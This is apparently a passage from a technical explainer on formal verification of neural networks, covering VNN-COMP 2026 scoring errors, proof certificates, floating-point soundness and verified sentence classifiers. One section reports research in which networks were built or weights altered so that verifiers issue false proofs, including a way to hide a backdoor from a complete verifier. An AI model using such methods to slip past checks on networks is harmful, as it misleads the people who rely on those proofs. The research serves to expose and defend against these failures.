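GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and each case took about 45 minutes. The prompts in this test had eight tokens with 1,024 numbers each, so the input could move in 8,192 directions. To save computation, the method tracked only 128 of these directions exactly and added the rest to the allowance. This explains much of the gap between the last two columns. Tracking more directions would narrow the gap but take longer.

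The same method did better on BERT-tiny, a transformer with 4.4 million parameters that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It certified that the classification would stay the same for 95% of the sentences, while attacks failed to change it for 98%.

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) computes tighter bounds by giving them adjustable parameters, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes. The method verified many robustness queries that existing methods could not, and its bounds improved most on earlier ones in deeper networks. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) looks for fairness guarantees over regions of embeddings, using incomplete methods for larger networks because exact verification is often infeasible. The developers of NeuralSAT also have a September 2026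 project, ZonoGPT, on verifying large GPT models.

All of this is far from the language models people use today. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 5,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. Current models also accept prompts of many thousands of tokens, and a useful property would have to cover prompts with different wording. For now, developers who want a proof about a system that contains a large language model can verify a small network attached to it. Networks like the competition's sentence classifiers, for example, have been proposed as filters that screen messages before a larger model receives them.

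## Can the solver's answer be trusted?

Running the model is enough to check a counterexample, but an unsat answer depends on the verifier correctly reading the files, computing bounds, splitting the query into cases and refuting every case. A bug in any of these steps can make a false property look proved. Suppose a verifier checks the false property that the output o of the three-input network is never negative, and a bug makes it skip the case where v1 is active. In the remaining case, o equals 2·i2 + i3, which is never negative, so the verifier returns unsat even though the input (1, 0, 0) gives −1.

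Rounding inside the verifier can cause the same problem. Most verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so a bound that is slightly below zero can be computed as slightly above it.

### Errors at VNN-COMP 2026

The competition's organisers checked every reported counterexample by running the network on it with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running trained networks, and ignored the output the tool reported. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. In the three-input network, for example, o is never below −1 for inputs that meet the precondition, but an input with i1 = 1.00005 gives −1.00005. In 2026 the input had to meet the precondition exactly. If the output missed its constraints by no more than 0.0001,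 the tool kept its points, but the organisers didn't use the counterexample to mark another tool's unsat answer as wrong.

They penalised eight of the 13 tools in the regular track:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on the sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on the sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
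| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts include sat answers that came without a valid counterexample, since the competition report lists them under "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug in the code that processed counterexamples before output. The results fit this account, because Agate ran an attack on the networks and yet had no valid counterexample in any benchmark. If Shriver is right, most of the 955 were not false proofs. But some of the sat answers were wrong. On a benchmark about power grids, Agate received 15 penalties, but α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties. Only the other seven could have counterexamples, so at least eight of the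 penalties must have been for claiming a counterexample to a property that holds.

The report doesn't break down NeuralSAT's 94 penalties in this way. Each one cancelled the points from 15 correct answers, and the penalties left NeuralSAT with a score of zero on two benchmarks. Without them it would have come third instead of fourth.

A low count doesn't prove that a tool is sound either, because an unsat answer is accepted unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2023 the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query about the vision transformers, and no other participant found a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues report that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used. ACT's 200 unrefuted proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 may be correct, but the competition's results can't confirm that. A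 false proof there is unlikely to be caught, because the benchmark's creators had removed most images for which a strong attack found a counterexample.

Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when they share components, because a bug in a shared component could give several tools the same wrong answer. SuperSimple computes its bounds with a library from the α,β-CROWN team, and the tools in first, second and fourth place all use the commercial solver Gurobi.

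### Queries with known answers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created the SAT ReLU benchmark to test verifiers on queries with known answers. It starts from 100 random 3SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. Manino turned each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The network's first output reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and its second output rises above 0 if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The query asks for an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so it is satisfiable exactly when the formula is.

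α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright settled all 100 queries. SuperSimple received 14 penalties. Some of these penalties may be because a counterexample here must consist of exact zeros and ones, so an attack that stops at 0.999 has not found one.

The organisers did not use the known answers for scoring in 2026, though they plan to explore doing so. This made little difference to SAT ReLU, where several tools found all 50 counterexamples and so would have exposed any false proof. The benchmark's main limitation is that its networks are too simple to reveal some bugs, such as errors in how a verifier handles convolution or softmax.

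SoundnessBench, with its planted counterexamples, covers more types of network. Zhou and colleagues used it to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, which some of them also develop, and in Marabou and NeuralSAT.

In the 2025 competition's version, every query had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues could treat any unsat answer as a likely bug. But developers who know this can avoid penalties by never letting their tool answer unsat, which is why Zhou and colleagues had mixed in queries without planted counterexamples. The 2026 version had 60 queries about two networks, and five tools each proved 14 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the other 46 queries and received its only penalty on the remaining one.

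The ACT team uses a test that needs no special benchmark. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value inside the network lies within the bounds the verifier computed. If a verifier computed an upper bound of 0.5 for the first sum in the small network, the input (1, 0, 0) would expose the error, because the sum there is 1.

These tests can uncover bugs, but a verifier that passes them all may still be wrong about the next query. To trust a particular unsat answer, a user needs evidence about that answer.

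### How a certificate works

A certificate is a checkable record of why a query is unsat. For ReLU networks, it is usually a tree of cases. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf is a case that the verifier refuted.

To show that a leaf is impossible, the certificate gives a multiplier for each linear equation in the query. The checker scales each equation by its multiplier and adds the results. Every equation has zero on its right-hand side, so any solution must make the combined left-hand side zero. If the bounds on the variables force that side below zero, no solution exists. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear equations and bounds have no common solution. The verifier can obtain the multipliers while it solves the linear program.

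Isac and colleagues demonstrate this on the three-input network by checking whether o can be −2 or lower. Simple ranges already rule this out, since o is never below −1, but the query is a convenient example. As before, s1 and s2 are the sums inside the two ReLUs, and v1 and v2 are the ReLUs' outputs. The encoding adds two variables for the gaps between output and sum, a1 = v1 − s1 and a2 = v2 − s2. Each gap is never negative and is zero when its ReLU is active.

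In the case where v1 is active, the certificate uses these multipliers:

| Equation | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| i1 − i2 − s1 = 0 | 1 | i1 − i2 − s1 |
| 2·i2 + i3 − s2 = 0 | −1 | −2·i2 − i3 + s2 |
| v2 − v1 − o = 0 | −1 | −v2 + v1 + o |
| v1 − s1 − a1 = 0 | −1 | −v1 + s1 + a1 |
| v2 − s2 − a2 = 0 | 1 | v2 − s2 − a2 |

The sums and the ReLU outputs cancel, which leaves:

> i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o = 0

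The checker finds the largest possible value of the left-hand side by using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative coefficient. Here i1 is at most 1, a1 is at most 0 because v1 is active, and o is at most −2. The other three variables are at least 0. The left-hand side is therefore at most 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so it can't be zero, and the case is impossible.

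For the inactive case, the third equation is enough. Multiplying it by −1 gives −v2 + v1 + o = 0. Since v2 is at least 0, v1 is at most 0 and o is at most −2, the left-hand side is at most −2, so it cannot equal 0. Both cases are impossible, so the query is unsat.

The same multipliers prove the harder expectation that o ≥ −i1. Its negation is o + i1 < 0. In the active case, the combined equation can be written as (o + i1) − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 = 0. The part in brackets is negative and nothing else on the left can be positive, so the equation has no solution. In the inactive case, −v2 + v1 + o is also negative, because o is below −i1 and therefore below 0.

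To check the whole certificate, a program has to do three things:

1. Confirm that every split covers both cases of a ReLU.
2. Add up the equations at each leaf, using the given multipliers.
3. Confirm that the bounds keep each total below zero.

The checker doesn't have to choose splits or search for multipliers. It also doesn't matter how the verifier found them, because a wrong multiplier can't produce a false proof. If the first multiplier in the table were 2 instead of 1, the left-hand side could reach 0, and the checker would reject the leaf.

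Certificates can also contain lemmas, which are bounds that the verifier derived while solving. In the example, 2·i2 + i3 is never negative, so the second ReLU is always active and a2 is 0. Multipliers can prove that the sum is never negative, but deriving a2 = 0 from that requires a separate rule about ReLUs, which must be built into the checker.

### PICID's proofs

PICID, the verifier by Isac and colleagues, writes its certificates in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solver proofs. An Alethe proof lists the constraints as assumptions, then derives new statements from them, naming the rule used at each step. For the small network, one leaf proves that v1 isn't active and the other proves that it is. The last step combines the two into a contradiction.

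Because the format is standard, PICID's developers did not have to write their own checker. They used Carcara, an existing program that has much less code than PICID and does its arithmetic exactly. They tested PICID on four sets of queries from earlier competitions. CERSYVE, the smallest set, concerns networks meant to show that a controller keeps a system safe. Running on 16 processor cores, PICID gave 598 unsat answers:

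| Queries | Unsat answers | Proof accepted | Proof with gaps | Proof rejected | Check unfinished | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CERSYVE | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Digit classifiers | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the proofs were valid. Carcara finished checking 532 proofs and fully accepted 527 of them. The 99% figure excludes answers without a proof and checks that ran out of time or memory. Of all 598 unsat answers, 88% had a fully accepted proof.

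PICID marks a gap in the proof, which Alethe calls a "hole", when its own test of the multipliers fails, usually because of rounding. Carcara then checks the rest and reports that the proof is incomplete. One of PICID's unsat answers on CERSYVE was wrong, since Marabou returned sat for the same query. The proof had gaps at the cases that PICID may have refuted incorrectly, so a user who read Carcara's report would have known not to rely on the answer. Carcara also rejected the proofs for two other CERSYVE queries. The properties in those queries may still be true, but PICID has not proved them.

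Writing the proofs takes extra time. Isac and colleagues compared a version of Marabou that kept proofs in its own format with one that wrote them in Alethe. The Alethe version took 1.18 to 1.6 times as long on unsat queries. Checking can take longer than solving. For ACAS Xu, PICID took about 10 minutes per proof on 16 cores, and Carcara took about 17 minutes to check each proof on one core.

The larger drawback is that PICID can't use many of the methods that make other verifiers fast. It refutes cases by linear programming, without the kind of bound propagation that the fastest tools use, because proofs for those methods are harder to produce. It also handles only ReLU networks, and the largest in the test had 1,024 neurons. Even so, it does far better than general-purpose SMT solvers that produce proofs. One of these, cvc5, didn't settle any ACAS Xu query in two hours.

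NeuralSAT can also produce proofs. It proved 135 ACAS Xu properties in an average of 76 seconds each, while PICID proved 110 in an average of about 10 minutes. But NeuralSAT's proofs contain less detail, so its checker has to call a MILP solver repeatedly to fill in the missing reasoning. The checks took 47 minutes on average, and the checker accepted proofs for only 58 of the 135 properties, compared with 98 for PICID. The MILP solver also uses floating-point arithmetic, so the checker can make the same rounding errors as the verifier. PICID's developers ran this comparison, and technical problems limited it to one set of queries.

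### Shorter proofs and verified checkers

A certificate grows with the number of cases. Verifiers also tend to record every lemma before they know which ones they will need. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove the unnecessary lemmas by working backwards from each leaf.

The signs in the combined equation show which bounds a leaf uses. In the active case above, a2 has a negative coefficient, so the proof relies on a2 being at least 0 and not on the lemma that a2 is also at most 0. The inactive case doesn't involve a2, so the lemma can be removed. If a leaf does need a lemma, the method examines the lemma's proof in the same way, and then looks for lemmas that the remaining proof could do without. Depending on the benchmark, the best version reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7%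 to 20% to the verifier's running time. PICID uses a variant of this method.

Another way to shorten a proof is to prove the property for a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates with two parts. One part proves that the smaller network allows every output the original can produce, and the other proves that the smaller network has the property.

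In the three-input network, for example, we could remove the first ReLU and let v1 be any number from 0 to 1. The first part of the certificate would show that v1 always lies in this range. The second would show that v2 − v1 is greater than −2 for every v1 in this range, which is true because v2 is never negative. This needs no split. But, as in the first section, the range of v1 alone isn't enough to prove that o is at least −i1.

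Elboher and colleagues suggest first using a fast verifier that doesn't produce certificates to establish that the query is unsat for the smaller network. Only then would a slower verifier repeat the work and write the proof. They leave implementing and evaluating this method for later.

A checker can have bugs too. Carcara is simpler than a verifier, but nobody has formally proved it correct. Isac and colleagues know of only one checker for neural network certificates that has been proved correct. It was written in the theorem prover Imandra, and it is limited to small networks because it doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use. Users who don't want to rely on Carcara can translate an Alethe proof into Isabelle/HOL, a long-established proof assistant, and check it there.

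Developers can also prove the verifier itself correct, which would make separate certificates unnecessary. The Rocq-NN-Roll prover does this with the proof assistant Rocq, but Isac and colleagues report that it can only handle networks with a few neurons.

Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal for the competition, but for now a tool can win without supplying any.

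### What a certificate leaves out

The checker can't verify that the constraints describe the right model or the right property. If no input can meet the precondition, a valid certificate can rely only on the contradictory input constraints, without using those that describe the network.

In the table above, 54 unsat answers have no proof because they came from preprocessing, the step that turns the network and the property into equations. PICID's proofs don't cover this step, so users must trust PICID for those answers. Carcara checked the proofs of the other unsat answers, but those proofs are only about the resulting equations, so a preprocessing bug that removed a real counterexample would go unnoticed.

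The certificate also does not cover an earlier step, in which developers convert the network from the program they trained it in, usually to the ONNX format, for verification. The proof is about the converted network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no precise mathematical definition of its operations. Its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence. Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently.

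Comparing the constraints with the original network on sample inputs, as described in the section on encoding, can reveal some of these errors. Small differences will remain even if every step is correct, because the certificate assumes exact arithmetic and the deployed network rounds its results.

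## Does the proof hold for the program that runs?

The proof may not hold for the program that runs, because most verifiers prove properties of a function over the real numbers, while a deployed model runs on a computer that rounds nearly every result. The size of the rounding errors depends on the precision of the numbers and the order in which the program adds them. In an ordinary network with 32-bit numbers, the errors are tiny and rarely change an answer. They matter more at lower precision and for properties that hold only by a small margin, and someone who chooses the weights can deliberately make them large.

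### One sum, two answers

A 64-bit floating-point number keeps 53 binary digits. It can store 2⁵³ exactly, but the next number it can store is 2⁵³ + 2, so a computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ rounds the result back to 2⁵³. The value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore depends on the order of the operations:

- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

The result of a calculation can also depend on its precision. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit.

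Every unit in a network adds up a list of products, and the network's mathematical definition doesn't fix the order. A program can add three numbers in three ways and ten numbers in more than 34 million. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, argue that a proof should cover the network as computers run it, with rounded numbers and any order of addition.

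### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically* sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. They call it *practically* sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce. They prove that interval analysis and its variants, the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness, don't guarantee practical soundness.

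The sum above shows why. A careful interval method rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it subtracts first, it gets the interval from 0 to 0, then adds 1 and returns 1 to 1. This is correct for real numbers, but a deployed program that adds first returns 0, which is outside the interval. If the interval method also adds first, its interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains both 0 and 1.

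Szász and colleagues then built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic. These networks misled every verifier they tested.

Earlier attacks had refuted individual proofs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took ordinary trained image classifiers and looked for images close to the limit of what MIPVerify, the MILP-based verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, would prove robust. They ran each network with five implementations of convolution from the PyTorch library. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a permitted change that altered the classification, which MIPVerify had ruled out. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

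Zombori and colleagues designed networks for which MIPVerify's answer was completely different from the network's real behaviour, and showed that an attacker could use them to hide a backdoor in an ordinary network. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

Verifiers with looser bounds might be safer, because the slack could absorb the rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a robustness checker that has loose bounds, computes in exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct. On three normally trained networks, the only false proofs Murray found were for input changes of about two millionths or less. A search through the test images found none at the usual sizes of change.

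The result was different when Murray altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the checker issued false proofs for at least 24 ordinary test images of digits, 204 of clothing and 370 from CIFAR-10. Those 370 were 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 images it had declared robust. A company checking a network from an outside supplier therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than one checking a network it trained itself.

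### From the verified file to the running system

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the ONNX file a verifier reads doesn't necessarily fix the order of the arithmetic. Two programs can therefore run the same file and get different outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a working group in the ONNX community preparing a version of the format for safety-related systems.

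Several later steps also affect the rounding:

- **Parallel execution.** A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts. If it combines them in whatever order they finish, the same program can give different outputs on two runs.
- **Compiler optimisations.** A compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Software for running networks also fuses whole layers into single steps.
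- **Very small numbers.** Some programs replace the smallest numbers with zero. Murray ran the networks without TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, because its 32-bit code does this.
- **Hardware.** Many accelerators work with 16-bit or even 8-bit floating-point numbers, which round much more coarsely.

An engineer can reduce this uncertainty. *TAO* (2025) describes tools such as FPRev, which works out the order in which a given system adds numbers, and libraries that always produce the same result. These libraries slow networks down and take extra engineering work.

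Manino and colleagues measured the effect of one such change by translating networks from an earlier VNN-COMP into C code. For 206 of 208 properties that verifiers had refuted, at least one reported counterexample still worked in C.

### Tolerances at VNN-COMP 2026

The competition's organisers face the same problem when they run a counterexample to check it. The tolerance they allowed in earlier years (see the previous section) could turn an unsat query into a sat one.

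The expectation that o is at least −i1 in the three-input network is true, so the query o + i1 < 0 is unsat. But o + i1 is exactly 0 at the input (0, 0, 0). A tolerance of 0.0001 relaxes the constraint to o + i1 < 0.0001, which (0, 0, 0) satisfies, so the relaxed query is sat even though the property holds.

Under the 2026 rules, (0, 0, 0) would still earn points but couldn't overturn another tool's proof. The organisers kept a tolerance for outputs because rounding can push a genuine counterexample slightly to the wrong side of a constraint. They also ran every counterexample on a CPU with the same version of ONNX Runtime. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes verdicts reproducible but doesn't settle borderline cases, since a different program could give a different verdict.

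### Proving the property with a margin

An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger bound than the one required. Suppose the program's output is always within δ of the exact output. A proof over the real numbers that o is at least −1.1 + δ then guarantees that the program's output is at least −1.1. The lowest exact output of the small network is −1, so the stronger bound holds for any δ up to 0.1.

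A margin doesn't help with the expectation that o is at least −i1, because o + i1 can be exactly 0. The expectation still holds for the rounded network, because v2 is never negative and v1 never exceeds i1. The bound on v1 holds because rounding to the nearest number never raises i1 − i2 above i1.

It is harder to find a δ that is certain to be large enough. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing, for example by verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. The rounding error could be larger than the gap, especially if an attacker designed the network.

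A guaranteed margin has to grow with the size of the numbers being added, even if their sum is small, so large intermediate values that cancel out can make the margin useless. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1, the standard limit on rounding error for any order of addition is about 4, which guarantees only that the computed result is between about −3 and 5.

Murray calculates a guaranteed margin for local robustness. The method doesn't use a solver. It computes a number L that limits how fast the winning class's lead over a rival can shrink as the input changes, so a change of size ε can reduce the lead by at most L·ε. It then adds E, a limit on the combined rounding errors at the original image and at every permitted variation of it. The network is robust if, for every rival class:

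> lead > L·ε + E

The new check rejected all the false proofs that Murray had found. On the networks with altered weights it certified nothing at the usual sizes of change, because E was too large.

For normally trained 32-bit networks, the margin usually only slightly reduces the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the method proves robust. With the basic version of the check, that share fell from 95.40% to 95.17% for handwritten digits, but from 35.95% to 16.96% for CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 loss to the task, since a network with the same hidden layers lost less than one percentage point on handwritten characters. CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the permitted change, and E grows with the size of the input. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic as well, to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case, raised the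 CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%.

The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network that takes up to a few minutes. The method certified nothing with 16-bit numbers. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks in which every operation follows the standard rounding rules. Murray leaves fused operations and specialised hardware to future work.

### Rounding outward

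Outward rounding, as in the interval example, protects a proof against the verifier's own rounding errors. To cover the network's rounding errors as well, the verifier must widen its bounds by the largest error that each operation in the deployed network could introduce. ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, does this.

The widening builds up from layer to layer. Murray compared the two methods on five networks, using a version of ERAN's analysis that undercounts the 32-bit rounding errors and so makes ERAN's results look better. The table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the method proved robust. Murray's figures are for the version with 64-bit measurements. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

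| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

In its standard 32-bit setting, ERAN proved 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on each of the others. ERAN also had the easier task, because its permitted changes were a subset of Murray's. It took between 92 and 547 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither method lost any proofs when it allowed for rounding, so an engineer who can run the network at that precision avoids most of the loss.

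The guarantee still depends on how the deployed program does its arithmetic. Jia and Rinard note that switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision accelerator could invalidate the guarantee, and they suggest that developers of such verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover.

### Integer networks

Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the device doesn't cap the sum along the way. So a proof about an integer-only network can exactly match what the device computes, for example by using the bit-vector encodings described earlier.

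Jia and Rinard suggest a related approach that keeps floating-point hardware. If all of a layer's inputs and weights are multiples of 0.25, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 0.0625. A program that computes 0.9374 or 0.9376 can then remove the error by rounding to the nearest multiple, 0.9375. This works as long as the error is less than 0.03125, half the spacing between multiples.

Integer networks are harder to verify. A ReLU over the real numbers has two straight pieces, while a unit with an 8-bit output can have 256 flat steps. Henzinger and colleagues explain that this makes linear programming, which many verifiers rely on, very inefficient. Their techniques were up to about a thousand times faster than earlier tools for quantised networks, but those tools could handle only small networks.

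More recent work studies both the theory and methods that need less computation. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) covers fixed-point and floating-point numbers, and includes the number of bits and the rounding rule in the definition of the verification problem. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes to analyse the error from storing a network in fewer bits. A guaranteed limit on this error could serve as the margin δ in a proof about the original network.

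### Verifying the code itself

Tools for checking ordinary software can also check the C code that runs a network, including its rounding, so they can find faults that don't exist in the real-number version. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases over the real numbers as its input increases. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for an input of about 15.000003. The second result is too small because the program rounds the denominator up.

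Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers, allowing 15 minutes for each. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11%, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. CBMC solved the most, 371, but it also gave 121 wrong answers. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, solved 162 with no errors. Its 2025 version solved 231 but got ten others wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

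The tools did best on single layers and activation functions. The test also included 331 queries about complete networks from VNN-COMP that had at most a few hundred neurons. CBMC solved 80 of these queries, and the other seven tools solved none.

The 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of functions such as the exponential up to each implementation. Some tools therefore assume such a function can return almost any value, which leads to false alarms. Giving CBMC the code of a mathematical library cut its wrong answers from 121 to 25, but also cut its correct answers from 371 to 354. A proof obtained this way holds only if the program uses the same library and the compiler preserves the order and rounding of the operations in the C code.

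## How much of what people want from a model can be stated and proved?

A solver can prove a property only if someone can write it as constraints, and many of the things people want from a model can't be written that way. No formula describes all photographs of pedestrians, or all the ways to ask a chatbot whether it is human. Engineers instead prove properties over sets of inputs they can describe with numbers, then have to argue that those sets cover the cases that matter. This argument is harder to make when the claim is about a whole program rather than a network, and harder still when it is about the program's effects on the world.

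### Which inputs matter

Cordeiro and colleagues call the inputs that a network will receive in operation the *data manifold*. For a camera, this is a tiny part of all possible grids of pixels, most of which look like static. Nobody needs a particular output for static, so a property should ideally cover only the manifold. But the manifold rarely has a precise definition, so properties usually cover a small region around each example in a dataset instead. Local robustness is one such property.

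These regions leave out most of the images a camera will take. Suppose a proof covers changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel of one photograph. Darkening the photograph by 20% changes a white pixel by 51/255, which is far outside the region, and so is a picture of a different person in the same street. Proofs for a million photographs would cover a million small regions, and a photograph of the next pedestrian would almost certainly be outside all of them.

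Some realistic changes to an image are easy to state. To cover darkening by up to 50%, an engineer can write each pixel as (1 − t) times its original value and let t range from 0 to 0.5. This adds one unknown and keeps the constraints linear. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, recommends properties about changes such as rotation and darkening, and notes that the right choice depends on the task. A network that identifies cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but one that inspects new cars in a factory should not. Each of these properties covers only altered versions of an existing photograph.

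### Using a generator to define the inputs

A generative network can describe a wider range of inputs. It turns a few numbers into an image, and its training makes the images resemble those in a dataset. If G is the generator and f is the network to check, the query becomes:

- z is within its permitted range
- x = G(z)
- y = f(x)
- not Q(y)

The solver now searches over z instead of pixels, so every counterexample is an image the generator can produce. The road-scene generators at VNN-COMP work similarly.

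The new assumption is that the generator can produce every image that matters. The three-input network shows what can happen if it can't. Its output o is −1 at (1, 0, 0), so the expectation that o is never negative is false. Suppose i2 was half of i1 in all the recorded examples, and a generator has learned this pattern. It turns two numbers z1 and z2, each between 0 and 1, into the input (z1, z1/2, z2). For these inputs o equals z1/2 + z2, which is never negative, so a solver would report the expectation as proved. The proof is correct for every input the generator can produce, but the generator can't produce (1, 0, 0), where the network still returns −1.

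Wing points out that any description of unseen data rests on assumptions, which may be the same ones used to build the model. If a generator and a pedestrian detector learn from the same photographs, both will probably miss the same unusual pedestrians. Wing suggests checking the description by other means, such as statistical tests, or starting with one simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it. Tests on new photographs could show how often the generator fails to match them, but the result would be an estimate, with the usual limits of sampling.

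### Sentences in boxes: safeNLP

The sentence classifiers at VNN-COMP, a benchmark named safeNLP, come from a method that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) describe in *NLP Verification*. They worked with two kinds of classifier. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", so that a chatbot can disclose that it is a machine. The other recognises medical questions, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. The method has four steps:

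1. Take a sentence and produce variants of it by adding typing errors, moving or deleting words, or asking a language model to rephrase it.
2. Use a language model to turn the sentence and its variants into vectors, which are lists of 30 numbers here.
3. Draw a box that just contains all these vectors.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same class.

Almost no point in such a box corresponds to a sentence, because the box contains infinitely many points and there are only finitely many sentences of any given length. Nobody can list the points that do, because there is no way to run the language model backwards from a vector to a sentence.

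An unsat answer covers every sentence whose vector lies in the box, including sentences nobody has thought of. A sat answer gives 30 numbers that the classifier gets wrong, but they may not be the vector of anything a person could type. The 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in this benchmark are all lists of numbers, so they don't show that the classifiers would get 662 sentences wrong.

A proof is also of little use if hardly any new sentences fall in the box. To measure this, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 new variants of the robot questions and counted how many landed in at least one box. They compared boxes around variants with plain cubes around single sentences, using the verifier ERAN and the same network each time:

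| Region around each sentence | Regions proved | New variants inside a region |
|---|---|---|
| Cube extending 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cube extending 0.05 in each direction | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Box around variants with changed words | 1.80% | 47.67% |

The small cubes have the highest share of proofs, which is the usual measure, but contain almost nothing except the sentences at their centres. The boxes contain far more, although ERAN could prove few of them. Training a network on the boxes and using a more precise verifier, Marabou, raised the share of boxes proved to 45%. The last column counts all regions, proved or not, and probably also overstates how much the boxes contain, because many of the new variants came from the same kinds of edit that defined the boxes. Questions phrased by real users may fall outside the boxes more often.

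In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues added rephrasings by Vicuna, an open chatbot, and discarded variants whose vectors were too different from the original's. They also looked for boxes that contained sentences of the other class. These are the results for the networks with the most proofs:

| | Robot questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 3,400 | 989 |
| Boxes proved | 21.89% | 73.47% |
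| New variants inside a proved box | 21.65% | 70.6% |
| Proved boxes that also contain a sentence of the other class | 3 | 0 |

Casadio and colleagues report the three faulty boxes as 0.09% of all 3,400, but Marabou proved only about 744 of those boxes, so the share among proved boxes is about 0.4%. Faulty boxes occurred in five of the 14 combinations of dataset, language model and network, always with the robot questions. Part of the problem is the labels. One of the unwanted sentences was "You a chump", and another asked whether a computer that can feel is a machine or a person, which is close to the questions the classifier should catch. The count is a minimum, since untested sentences may also fall in the boxes.

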